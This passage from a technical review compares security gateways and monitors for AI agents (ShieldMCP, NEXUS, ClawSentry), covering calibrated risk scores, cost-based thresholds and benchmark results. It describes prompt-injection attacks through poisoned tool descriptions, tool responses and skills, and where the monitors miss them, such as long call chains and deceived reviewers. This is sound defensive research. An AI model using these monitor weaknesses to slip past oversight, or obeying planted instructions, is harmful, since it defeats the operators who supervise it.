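For Qwen3, the best threshold was 0.60, which lowered the cut-off for prompt injection from 0.70 to 0.42 and the other cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.30. On the test half, detection rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%, and F1 from 56.2% to 79.8%. For Gemma 4, recalibration raised F1 only from 87.6% to 88.5%.

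Qwen3 had scored many of the attacks just below the original threshold. The new threshold caught 78 more attacks and added six false positives, whereas OR had caught 59 more and added 47. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, each extra detection would come with about 84 false alarms under the new threshold and about 800 under OR. These results come from a single split of one synthetic collection, so the exact threshold shouldn't be copied. But an operator whose detector seems weak should try moving its threshold before adding a second detector, since a badly placed threshold can make a useful model look poor.

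### ShieldMCP's separate checks

*Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026), presented in the industry track of the Association for Computational Linguistics' July meeting, describes ShieldMCP, a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. ShieldMCP applies separate checks to tools, inspecting three things at different times, and never combines the results into a total.

The first check covers tool descriptions, which the agent reads when deciding which tool to use. The gateway compares each description with a stored fingerprint and requests new authorization if it has changed. It also searches new descriptions for hidden text and runs a small classifier that scores how likely they are to contain planted instructions. If the score exceeds 0.72, the gateway quarantines the tool until a person reviews it.

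The second check examines the parameters of each outgoing call. It verifies their type and range and searches them for text that could act as a command in another system. The third check examines the tool's response. A classifier looks for instructions in text that should contain only information, and the gateway wraps the response in markers that label it as untrusted. The gateway also tracks which data flowed into which later calls. If a response leads to a tool call that wasn't in the original plan, the gateway raises a high-severity alert.

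Any of these checks can act alone, so the whole system resembles an OR rule. The test used 487 attack cases, each run three times on five language models. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defense | Text patterns | Model as judge | ShieldMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool descriptions | 74.1 | 58.3 | 23.7 | 8.6 |
| Instructions in tool responses | 47.2 | 41.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 |
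| Chains of tool calls | 91.3 | 84.7 | 42.1 | 14.2 |
| **Average** | **70.9** | **61.4** | **28.1** | **9.5** |

The average is the plain mean of the three rows. The 487 cases also include compromised software packages and servers that change their behavior after approval, but Yergattikar gives no separate results for those.

The 9.5% attack success rate doesn't measure how many attacks ShieldMCP detected. About 29% of the attacks failed even without a defense, and the markers around tool responses may have stopped others without the gateway flagging them. Yergattikar doesn't report results with individual checks switched off, so there is no way to tell how much each check contributed or whether 0.72 is a good cut-off.

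On 200 harmless tasks, completion fell slightly, from 98.5% to 96.8%, a loss of three or four tasks. The main causes were wordy tool descriptions and legitimate but unusual parameters. The median added delay was modest, at 118 milliseconds per call. Completion is measured per task, and an agent may recover from a blocked call, so the drop in completion can't be converted into a false-positive rate or used to estimate precision.

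The result may not carry over to current agents. The five language models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024, and newer models could be easier or harder to mislead. The test also didn't include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack to get past it, so the 9.5% is best read as the success rate of attackers who don't know about ShieldMCP. Yergattikar acknowledges that the system's effectiveness against adaptive attacks is an open question.

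### Clear reasons and weak signals

ShieldMCP still grades its responses, but according to which check fired. A suspicious description leads to quarantine, a changed one to a request for authorization, and an unexpected tool call to an urgent alert. In each case, the person who receives the alert knows where to look. Someone who receives a Proxilion score of 88 doesn't, unless the gateway also lists the findings behind it.

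Separate checks are also easier to correct. If wordy descriptions cause too many false alarms, the operator can raise the 0.72 cut-off or make an exception for one tool without affecting the parameter checks. In a weighted sum, changing one analyzer's weight can change the response to any call on which that analyzer finds something.

The drawback is that separate checks never combine weak evidence. A tool with a description score of 0.70 passes the first check, and if its parameters and responses each look only slightly odd, it passes those checks too. Attacks spread over several calls exploit this weakness most directly. Chains of tool calls had the highest success rate against ShieldMCP, even though it tracks data between calls, and its tracking worked poorly on chains of more than four calls.

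Some evidence is also too unreliable to act on alone but still useful. In a separate test by Gosmar and Dahl on 100 longer conversations, the behavioral check caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every one in which someone repeated a question for a good reason. Under OR, all 25 become false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl recommend giving the check's finding to the language model or the coordinator as one more piece of evidence, which is similar to giving it a modest weight in a composite score.

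Designers of web firewalls faced the same choice years earlier. CRS is a widely used set of free rules for firewalls that protect websites. In its older mode, any matching rule could block a request. CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* describes that approach as easier to understand and faster, because checking stops at the first match. But the log then shows only that match, and several minor findings can't add up to a block. Since version 3.0, CRS has scored requests by default instead.

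The newer method, described in CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, keeps much of OR's directness. A critical finding adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The firewall blocks a request once its total reaches 5, so one critical finding or two warnings are enough. CRS adds the points instead of averaging them, which avoids masking.

This works only while the threshold stays at 5. More than 50 rules cover one common attack, inserting database commands into a web form, so a real case can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer attack may match a single rule and score 5. An operator who raises the threshold to 10 to reduce false alarms will still stop the common attack but miss the rare one, even when the finding is certain.

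A detector can also give the wrong reason for an alert. Gemma 4 flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks in the Sentinel test but put only eight in the right category, labeling most of the others as prompt injection. If the coordinator revoked credentials for identity attacks and quarantined the sender for prompt injections, it would choose the wrong response to most of the identity attacks Gemma 4 flagged.

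## NEXUS: learned weights, calibrated risk and thresholds set from costs

Proxilion's thresholds are round numbers, and CARE's developers tuned theirs on labeled commands. Operators can also use decision theory to set thresholds. They estimate the probability that a call is an attack, assign a cost to each type of error, and choose the response with the lowest expected cost.

### The cheapest response

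Take a monitor that can only allow or block, and let p be the probability that a call is an attack. Blocking a harmless call costs C_false, and allowing an attack costs C_miss. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_false and that of allowing is p × C_miss, so blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a false block, the threshold is an attack probability of 1/51, or about 2%. The monitor should then block even a call that is 97% likely to be harmless. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *OverAct* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent deciding whether it needs a tool.

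Setting thresholds from costs is older than computer security. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a machine for reading damaged print that minimizes expected risk and can reject a character instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the usual form of Chow's rule: an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the machine rejects whenever the probability of the more likely answer is no more than 1 − c. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for choosing among several responses, each with its own cost for each true state of the world.

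A monitor with four tiers needs eight costs. The ones below are invented.

| Response | Cost if harmless | Cost if an attack | Expected cost at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Alert | 1 | 400 | 40.9 |
| Block | 20 | 50 | 23 |
| Terminate | 200 | 0 | 180 |

At 10% the cheapest response is to block. Each threshold is the probability at which two neighboring responses cost the same:

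- Allow and alert: 1,000p = (1 − p) + 400p, so p = 1/601, or about 0.17%.
- Alert and block: (1 − p) + 400p = 20(1 − p) + 50p, so p = 19/369, or about 5.1%.
- Block and terminate: 20(1 − p) + 50p = 200(1 − p), so p = 180/230, or about 78%.

These thresholds are far from 50, 70 and 90. If a block threshold of 70 meant a 70% chance of an attack, the two-action formula would imply that a false block costs 2.3 times as much as a missed attack, which few operators would accept.

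### When an analyst's time costs more

Suppose each alert costs more of an analyst's time, whether or not the call is an attack, and nothing else changes.

| Cost of reading one alert | Alert from | Block from | Terminate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 5.1% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 4.1% | 78% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 78% |
| 15 | never | 2.1% | 78% |

As the cost of an alert rises, the alert tier shrinks from both ends. The lowest-risk calls in the tier no longer justify an alert, and blocking the highest-risk ones outright costs less than asking someone first. Once an alert costs more than about 12.4, the tier disappears. In its proofs for a robot that can execute, ask or refuse, *CATWAY* (2026) gives the general condition that the middle response survives only if its upper threshold is higher than its lower one.

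*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a robot can repair a fault based on its own diagnosis or first ask a person. If a question has a cost of 1, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82% sure of its diagnosis. The threshold falls to 59% at a cost of 3 and 24% at a cost of 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. The calculation assumes that people's answers are right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The cost of 400 for alerting on an attack depends on a similar unstated assumption, that an analyst often reacts in time to limit the damage. If analysts never did, alerts would add cost without reducing the damage.

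The loss from a wrong decision also differs from call to call. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment, where the loss from fraud is the size of the payment. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The possible harm from an agent's calls varies at least as much, from deleting a temporary file to deleting a production database. *CASEL* (2026) therefore multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by an estimate of the consequence, and uses the result to choose among six responses, including a sandbox run and a request for approval. An operator with a simpler gateway could get part of the benefit by setting separate thresholds for two or three classes of tool.

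### Scores that aren't probabilities

None of this works on a hand-weighted score, such as the customer-data email's 38.5, because the score isn't a probability. Even when a model outputs probabilities, they may be wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal.

An operator who has labeled calls can avoid the problem without using probabilities, by trying different thresholds on the raw score and keeping those with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to give extreme probabilities but rank cases well. Alternatively, the operator can calibrate the scores, converting each into an estimated probability, which makes it possible to change the costs later without repeating the search.

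Calibration has no effect on a threshold set as a percentile. A rule that flags the top 1% of calls flags the same calls after any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirmed this for image models, where one such conversion changed no decisions in any of 88 comparisons. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the same conversion cut the error rate among accepted images from 7.9% to 5.4% on one data source.

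### Nine features of a plan

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, test a monitor that has a calibrated score with learned weights. Published in July 2026, it examines an agent's plan, the list of tool calls the agent intends to make, before any of them runs. The score uses nine features:

- the number of steps
- the numbers of file, database and network steps (three features)
- the number of different tool categories
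- the total estimated cost
- whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data, or deletes something (three features)

Logistic regression turns the features into a probability. It is still a weighted sum, but the sum gives the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Training finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. The weights needn't add up to 1 and can be negative, and two features that carry the same information split the weight between them. Learned weights therefore avoid the worst faults of the weighted average. Suppose, with invented weights, that w₀ is −7 and that confidential data leaving the company adds 5. Analyzers that find nothing add 0, so they don't dilute this finding. The sum for the email is −2, which gives a probability of about 12%, and blocking has the lowest expected cost.

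NEXUS would have trouble assessing that email, because none of its nine features records who receives the data. A plan that queries the database and emails the results to the company's own leadership could have the same feature values.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A regression's outputs look like probabilities but can be wrong, so Hossain and colleagues set aside 60 labeled plans to correct them and compared two methods of doing so.

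Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. It has only two parameters, one for the steepness of the curve and one for its position, so it can work with few examples.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that may never go down. If six plans, in order of score, are labeled harmless, harmless, unsafe, harmless, unsafe and unsafe, the third and fourth are in the wrong order. The method averages their labels, so the six probabilities of being unsafe become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It can fit any rising pattern, but with little data the lowest and highest probabilities are unreliable. If an attack gets a probability of exactly 0, the expected cost of allowing it is 0, however much damage it would do. *Beyond ECE* (2026) measured this kind of overconfidence on 15 datasets and found six risky with the raw scores, eleven after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling.

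The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the calls in a bin have an average prediction of 0.3 and half of them are attacks, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

| NEXUS score | Expected calibration error |
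|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 |

Platt scaling reduced the error about 6.5-fold. Isotonic regression did slightly better, but Platt scaling is a sensible choice with only 60 plans, of which perhaps a dozen were harmless.

The figure of 0.013 is hard to believe, though. It comes from 128 test plans in 15 bins, fewer than nine plans per bin on average, and another result contradicts it. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the calibrated score flagged 39 of the 103 unsafe plans and none of the 25 harmless ones. Of the 89 plans that scored below 0.70, 64 (72%) were unsafe. If the scores were accurate probabilities, fewer than 70% of those plans would be unsafe, and far fewer if many of them scored near zero.

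### Why the thresholds made no difference

The score plays a small part in NEXUS. Nine fixed rules check each plan for things like missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspent budgets, and an argument inspector searches for passwords, sensitive paths and suspicious web addresses. Each finding has a severity. The monitor then applies the first line that fits in this list.

| Condition | Response |
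|---|---|
| Two or more critical findings | block |
| One critical finding, score 0.75 or above | block |
| One critical finding, score below 0.75 | ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity finding | ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity finding | return the plan for revision |
| No such finding, score 0.70 or above | ask the user to confirm |
| Anything else | allow |

The paper's default thresholds are 0.75 and 0.70. A search on validation data selected 0.30 and 0.10, but the main text reports the same F1 for both pairs. Hossain and colleagues take this as a sign that the test data did not leak into the choice of thresholds, and they tell operators that the thresholds can be moved without weakening safety.

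The list of rules suggests a simpler explanation. F1 counts a plan as flagged whether the monitor blocks it, asks for confirmation or returns it, so the first threshold, which only decides between blocking and asking, can't affect F1 at all. The second threshold can, but only for plans that trigger no serious finding and score between 0.10 and 0.70. The test evidently contained almost none. (An appendix gives the two F1 values as 95.3% and 94.9%, a difference of about one plan.)

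Scores can also bunch together, which makes a threshold look unimportant. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores plans partly by whether their actions can be undone or compensated for, admits those that score at least 0.80. Its 979 admitted plans had only four scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 removes no plans, but raising it slightly further removes 105. The scores of NEXUS's test plans probably bunch too, because nearly all of the 428 cases came from templates, and plans from one template can have almost identical features.

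The test is also small, and its size is reported inconsistently. The paper describes a split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, which would leave about 64 test plans. It then reports 300 training plans, 63 validation plans and 128 test plans, a total of 491. Since the training and test plans already account for all 428 plans, the validation plans apparently also belong to one of those sets, most likely the test set. The defaults' small advantage in choosing the right response, 66.7% against 65.1%, matches 42 and 41 correct out of 63, a difference of one plan.

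A high F1 is also easy to get here, because 80% of the test plans are unsafe. A monitor that flagged every plan would score 89.2%. One of the comparison models, a small neural network, has exactly the figures that such a monitor would get.

The developers tried to set thresholds from costs. Their formula penalizes allowed attacks and flagged harmless plans, then adds a cost for each response: 0 for allowing, 0.1 for a revision, 0.3 for a confirmation and 1 for a block. They tested 25 combinations of the two penalties, and the best thresholds were 0.75 and 0.70 every time. It would be odd for costs to have so little influence, and the formula is probably the cause. It adds 1 for a block even when the plan is an attack, so a confirmation always scores better than a block for a flagged plan. The best block threshold should then be the one that blocks the fewest plans, yet both selected thresholds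 were lower than 0.85, which the developers also tried. Giving each response separate costs for harmless plans and attacks would correct the formula.

### What the full system achieved

The full system caught 97 of the 103 unsafe test plans and flagged one of the 25 harmless ones. These counts give an F1 of 96.5%, slightly above the published 94.9%. One false positive in 25 is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%.

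The rules separated safe plans from unsafe ones just as well without the score. The score did improve the choice among the four responses, which was right for 82 plans instead of 47. The whole gain comes from 35 plans with one critical finding, all of which the score correctly moved from confirmation to a block. But a rule that blocks on any critical finding would have moved the same 35. The paper doesn't test that rule, so it is unclear how much the learned weights contributed.

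The argument inspector's contribution is uncertain too. The paper reports that it raises F1 on sensitive data from 27.3% to 100%, yet switching it off leaves the overall F1 unchanged. These results can't both be right, because that category makes up 19 of the 103 unsafe plans and a gain that large would change the overall F1.

| Test | Cases | F1, rules alone | F1, full NEXUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic plans | 128 | 94.9% | 94.9% |
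| Planted instructions | 200 | 100% | 99.5% |
| R-Judge: recorded agent runs | 564 | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| AgentHarm: harmful and harmless tasks | 352 | 59.1% | 59.1% |

On R-Judge, the full system caught seven more unsafe runs than the rules did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). On AgentHarm, it flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Hossain and colleagues explain that the harmful and harmless tasks in this benchmark often use the same tools and differ only in what the user wants, which the monitor has no information about.

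NEXUS takes a median of 0.2 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, so a gateway could run it on every plan and reserve slower checks for cases where its result is uncertain.

### Learned weights or chosen ones

Learned weights are worth using when there are enough labeled attacks from the kind of traffic the monitor will process. They are most useful when analyzers overlap, as some of Proxilion's do. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a study of threat scores in cybersecurity, recommends Platt's version of logistic regression for combining several scores for the same problem. An operator could use this method to combine the separate scores from a gateway's existing analyzers into one calibrated probability.

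The difficulty in learning weights is getting enough reliable labels. An operator who has seen ten attacks can't estimate 24 weights from them, so hand-set weights with a few hard rules are safer. Synthetic attacks only partly make up for the shortage. The NEXUS developers wrote the templates and decided which plans counted as unsafe, so the regression mostly recovers their own opinions about danger. This can still be useful, since a designer may find it easier to label examples than to choose weights, but the resulting weights deserve no more trust than ones the developers had chosen directly.

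The score's performance depends heavily on its training set. Retraining it on records from another source, R-Judge, raised F1 from 84.8% to 89.2%, where each test used records left out of training. That 4.4-point gain is well above the full system's 1.2-point gain over the rules.

Tuning for one goal can also worsen performance on another. *STARS* (2026) combines a fixed rating of a skill with a score for the particular request, and chooses the two weights using validation data. Weights that relied mainly on the request score often ranked more of the dangerous cases at the top, but they could also make the probabilities less accurate and the results more sensitive to the choice of thresholds. A good ranking is enough for a team that reviews the 50 highest scores each day, but a gateway that blocks automatically at 5.1% needs accurate probabilities.

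### When attacks change after training

A monitor's training data goes out of date in two ways. The simpler one is a change in the base rate. If a score is accurate where a share b of calls are attacks, Elkan shows how to correct it for a new share b′. Written in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the correction is

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

The correction is large for NEXUS. About 80% of the plans in its data are unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. A score of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1, so a plan at the block threshold is slightly less likely to be unsafe than the average plan in the data. If one plan in 1,000 is an attack, the same score corresponds to an attack probability of about 0.075%, and under the invented costs above the right response is to allow the plan. To match the three cost-based thresholds, the operator would have to set NEXUS's thresholds at about 0.87, 0.995 and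 0.99993. Sixty calibration plans are too few to distinguish between the last two.

The correction also works in the other direction. On an ordinary day, when one call in 1,000 is hostile, a call with a 1% probability of being hostile warrants an alert. If an incident like the one in July raised the hostile share to 30%, the same call would have a probability of about 81%, enough to end the session. The operator would first have to notice the change, and a sudden rise in the average score may be the earliest sign of it.

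Elkan's formula assumes that attacks and harmless calls still look the way they did in training and only their proportions have changed. New attack methods break this assumption, and no formula can correct the score without fresh labels. Hossain and colleagues simulated the problem with 200 plans that avoided the vocabulary in their rules. According to the published table of outcomes, NEXUS allowed 23 of the 165 unsafe plans and flagged 16 of the 35 harmless ones. It never returned a plan for revision, although it should have returned 40. The harmless plans were apparently all chosen to look suspicious, so the false-positive rate would be lower on ordinary work.

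The language model GPT-4o was better at detecting problems in the same plans, with an F1 of 95.6% against 88.1%, and took about 1.2 seconds per plan. But it chose the right response for only 55.5% of them, so deciding how to respond was much harder than detecting a problem, even for a reviewer that could read the whole plan.

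## ClawSentry: a score that sends calls to further review

Proxilion and CARE can both send calls with middling scores to a language model, but their scores still determine most responses. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) describes a free gateway for coding agents in which the composite score has a smaller role. The score mainly determines how closely the gateway examines a call, and hard rules can overrule it in either direction. The paper's tests give agents poisoned skills, which contain hostile instructions or scripts, and measure work lost to the attack separately from work lost to blocking.

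### The formula

ClawSentry rates each call on six measures:

- D₁: how dangerous the tool is
- D₂: how sensitive the target is
- D₃: how destructive the command is
- D₄: how risky or unusually fast the session's recent calls have been
- D₅: how little the operator trusts the agent or its workspace
- D₆: how strong the signs of planted instructions are

In version 0.6.6 of ClawSentry, D₄ and D₅ run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 3. The gateway first calculates a base score B, then adjusts it for planted instructions to get the composite score S:

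B = w₁ × max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + w₂D₄ + w₃D₅

S = B × (1 + λD₆ / 3)

The high-security settings used in the tests are w₁ = 0.40, w₂ = 0.25, w₃ = 0.15 and λ = 0.70. A score of 0.50 is medium risk, 1.20 is high and 1.80 is critical.

Taking the maximum of the three measures prevents triple counting. Suppose an agent deletes a password file from the command line. The tool is dangerous, the target is sensitive and the command is destructive, so all three measures could be 3, but they describe a single deletion. Adding them would contribute 0.40 × 9 = 3.60 to the score, twice the critical threshold, while the maximum contributes 0.40 × 3 = 1.20.

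For the email with the customer data, suppose the measures have the invented values below.

| Measure | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of tool (2), target (2) and command (0) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Session risk | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distrust of the agent | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Base score B** | | | **0.95** |

The email scores 0.95, which is medium, if there is no sign of planted instructions. If the agent has just read a document with hidden instructions and D₆ is 3, the score is 0.95 × 1.70 = 1.615, which is high. If the sign is weak (D₆ = 1), the score is 1.17, which is still medium.

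Because D₆ is a multiplier, it most affects calls that are already dangerous. A trusted agent that reads a harmless file in a quiet session scores 0, however suspicious the surrounding text is. This is reasonable because instructions hidden in that text do no damage until the agent acts on them.

A drawback of using the maximum is that once one measure reaches 3, the other two have no effect on the score. Version 0.6.6 rates the command-line tool bash at 3, so on that rating alone, listing the files in a folder would score as high as deleting them. In the tested system, the gateway also classifies command-line tools by what the command does, which should reduce the problem.

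Operators who install version 0.6.6 with its default settings won't get the tested behavior. The defaults are w₁ = 0.60 and λ = 0.50, with thresholds at 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2. For a trusted agent in a session with the maximum session risk, the most dangerous call scores 1.70 with the test settings, which is high, and 2.30 with the defaults, which is critical. A call with no danger of its own scores 0.50 either way, but that is medium with the test settings and low with the defaults. In these two cases, the test settings send more calls to review, and the score blocks fewer.

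### Rules that overrule the score

Tool, target and command together contribute at most 1.20 to the score, so under the formula alone, a trusted agent that deletes the password file at the start of a session would be rated high rather than critical. ClawSentry covers such cases with hard rules that rate a call critical, whatever the formula gives, if a high-danger tool acts on stored credentials or system files, or if the gateway recognizes the command as highly dangerous. These rules work like the minimum scores for skills, but apply to live calls.

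Another hard rule instead rates a pure read of an ordinary project file as low, unless there are signs of planted instructions. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set D₄ to 2, which adds 0.50 and is enough by itself for a medium rating. An agent making 200 calls a minute to the same tool makes about 17 in five seconds, so without this rule all its harmless reads would be rated medium. Its harmless edits are not exempt and probably cause many unnecessary reviews.

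The gateway also remembers which actions it has denied in a session, so that it can examine a repeated attempt more closely.

The actions Errico forbids stay forbidden even if a message claims that the chief executive urgently needs one. Other rules depend on context. One of his sample rules, which fits the customer-data email exactly, denies any email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. If two rules match the same call and disagree, their priorities resolve the conflict. The email rule has a priority of 100, and the sample rule against deleting a database has 1,000.

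### Three stages of review

ClawSentry is a cascade with three stages. The fixed rules and the score come first and take less than 0.3 milliseconds, according to the documentation for version 0.6.6. In that version, the gateway allows low-risk calls, blocks critical ones and sends medium ones to review.

In the next stage, a language model reviews the call once, with a limit of three seconds. The review combines the model's judgment of the call's purpose with 25 attack patterns, which cover threats such as data theft and misuse of privileges. Operators can replace the patterns without changing the rest of the system.

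The gateway starts an investigating agent if that review is inconclusive and the call meets further conditions, or if a rule requires it. The agent can take several turns, for up to 30 seconds, to read files in the workspace and the session history. It can't run commands, change files or use the network. Wang and colleagues restrict it because it has to read material that an attacker may have written, and a hijacked agent with full access could do damage itself.

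A reviewer can raise a call's risk freely, but lowering it requires a separately validated clearance that applies only to that call and its effect. No clearance can cancel a hard rule's finding. This asymmetry makes sense because wrongly raising the risk delays some work, while wrongly lowering it may let an attack through, as happened with CARE's reviewer.

Version 0.6.6 was stricter, and later stages could raise the risk but not lower it. This limits the harm from a deceived reviewer, but it also prevents a model from correcting a false alarm from the first stage. Clearances allow such corrections, but an attacker who deceives the reviewer might obtain one, and the reviewer's lack of write access wouldn't prevent that. If the models are unavailable, the first stage's decision stands, and calls that need a review don't run.

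ClawSentry runs a separate review before an agent first uses a skill. Fixed rules check the package for suspicious structures and for mismatches between what it declares and what it does. A read-only agent then examines the cases the rules don't resolve. The gateway stores the result and repeats the review if the package changes.

### The defer tier

The gateway allows, defers or blocks each call. A deferred call waits until a person has looked at the evidence and approved or refused the call.

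Errico's AARM specification defines this tier in more detail. Deferral is for calls whose risk the monitor can't determine because the context is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. His example is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The user's request is vague and none of the agent's earlier actions explains the change, but it might still be legitimate. A conforming system must be able to defer a call, as well as allow it, deny it, modify it or ask for a person's approval. Approval is for calls that the monitor can assess but a person has to authorize, while a deferred call needs more information, which could come from another system.

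The specification also requires the monitor to track deferred calls and preserve their order relative to other operations, because a later step may depend on a call that is still waiting. A gateway can easily hold a call, but it may have no way to learn more about it. It can't see the agent's reasoning, so a person will probably still have to decide many of the deferred calls.

Deferral also depends on the program that runs the agent. In version 0.6.6, the optional connection to OpenAI's Codex refuses a command whether the gateway returns "defer" or "block", and the connection to Kimi CLI doesn't fully support deferral. An operator who relies on this tier should check that deferred calls actually wait.

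No one was available to review deferred calls in the tests, so every deferral counted as a block. Wang and colleagues conclude that more tasks would succeed in a deployment with a reviewer. But more attacks might succeed too, because people approve dangerous calls, as the testers in Anthropic's blind test mostly did.

### How many calls reach a model

Wang and colleagues counted the reviews in 300 test runs, using five different models as reviewers.

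| Stage | Events or requests | Share of first-stage events |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and score | 8,310 | 100% |
| Single model review | 1,036 | 12.5% |
| Investigating agent | 114 | 1.37% |
| Both model stages | 1,150 | 13.8% |

A call that goes through both model stages counts twice, so the share of calls that reached at least one model was between 12.5% and 13.8%. That is less than half the 30% assumed in Proxilion's cost calculator. The total for both stages varied little between reviewers, from 12.2% to 15.5%.

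The count excludes reviews of new packages, which averaged 2.3 per run, and one request to the investigating agent can involve several turns. Wang and colleagues report no measured times. At the documented limits of 3 and 30 seconds, the two model stages would add an average of at most about 0.8 seconds per event. But a call that waits half a minute for the investigating agent would noticeably interrupt work.

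These runs all came from a benchmark of attacks, so the share of calls sent to further review could differ on ordinary work. The low volume also doesn't prove that the score selects the right calls. An attack that the first stage rates as low gets no further review, and the paper doesn't report how many of the successful attacks passed this way. That number would help an operator decide whether to lower the medium threshold or find a better reviewer.

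### Attack success with and without the gateway

The main test uses SkillsSafety, a benchmark of 155 cases in which an agent has an ordinary task and a poisoned skill. The figures are percentages.

| Agent | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, ClawSentry | Task success, unprotected | Task success, ClawSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 12.50 | 38.7 | 25.66 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8 | 15.03 | 42.6 | 30.07 |
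| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5 | 12.40 | 37.4 | 23.14 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2 | 9.09 | 20.6 | 15.58 |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7 | 10.20 | 31.0 | 16.33 |

Attack success falls for every agent, from a range of 33.5–49.7% to 9.09–15.03%. Task success also falls for every agent, by 5.0 to 14.7 points.

Some features of the test may have made the gateway's results look better. Eight of the ten people who wrote the ClawSentry paper also wrote SkillsSafety. Nobody designed the attacks with knowledge of ClawSentry's rules, which a determined attacker might have. The test program also gave the gateway the file locations each task needed, and an operator would have to enter these by hand or go without them. For Claude Code with GLM-5.1, technical failures removed 34 of the 155 cases, so its figure of 12.40% is less certain than the others.

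The gateway also reduced successful attacks on SkillInject, a benchmark from a different group. Attacks hidden in legitimate tasks succeeded in 27.7% to 53.9% of cases without the gateway and 2.6% to 14.3% with it. Task success fell by 0.7 points for Codex with GPT-5.4, which is the result given in the paper's abstract and the best of the five. It fell by 13.8 points for MiniMax-2.7 and 14.8 for Kimi-K2.5.

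When neither the task nor the skill is hostile, few tasks fail with the gateway in place. Four of the agents attempted 58 such tasks each, and 98.7% succeeded with ClawSentry, compared with 100% without it. That is about three failures in 230. Like ShieldMCP's completion figures, these measure task success rather than the false-positive rate for calls.

The review of new packages makes more mistakes. In a separate test with 48 poisoned and 53 clean packages, one reviewer model caught all the poisoned ones and blocked four clean ones (7.5%). Another caught 43 poisoned ones and blocked three clean ones (5.7%). With so few clean packages in the test, the true rate of blocking clean packages could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

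The measured rates seem high for a system that completed 98.7% of clean tasks. One possible reason is that the package test used different reviewer models from the main tests. Another is that agents can sometimes finish a task without the blocked skill.

### Damage from the attack and damage from blocking

Task success could fall because the gateway stops legitimate work or because the poisoned skill has already ruined the task. Wang and colleagues separated these causes by running Codex with GPT-5.4 on 60 cases under four conditions.

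| Condition | Tasks completed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 26 | 43.3% |
| Clean skill | 30 | 50.0% |
| Poisoned skill, no gateway | 19 | 31.7% |
| Poisoned skill, ClawSentry | 15 | 25.0% |

Replacing the clean skill with a poisoned one lowers the agent's performance by 18.3 points before the gateway does anything, and blocking lowers it by another 6.7. The attack therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 25-point gap between a clean skill and a protected session. The agent even performs worse with the poisoned skill than with no skill.

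This comparison doesn't account for the losses in the main test. Both task-success columns there come from sessions with a poisoned skill, so the unprotected figures already include the attack's damage. The fall of 5.0 to 14.7 points is the additional loss with ClawSentry in place. For Codex with GPT-5.4, that loss was 13.0 points in the main test and 6.7 in the 60-case sample. The difference could come from the small sample or from the main test's unprotected figures, which Wang and colleagues took from the benchmark's published results instead of rerunning the tests.

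The 6.7 points amount to four tasks. ClawSentry completed two more tasks than the unprotected agent in one of the benchmark's six categories, where blocking apparently kept the agent from being misled, and six fewer across three others. If the gateway had no effect on task success, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

It may also be better to lose some of these tasks. The benchmark scores the task and the attack separately, so a session in which the agent finishes its report but leaks a password counts as a completed task. Counting only the sessions in which the task succeeded and the attack failed would give operators a more useful figure.

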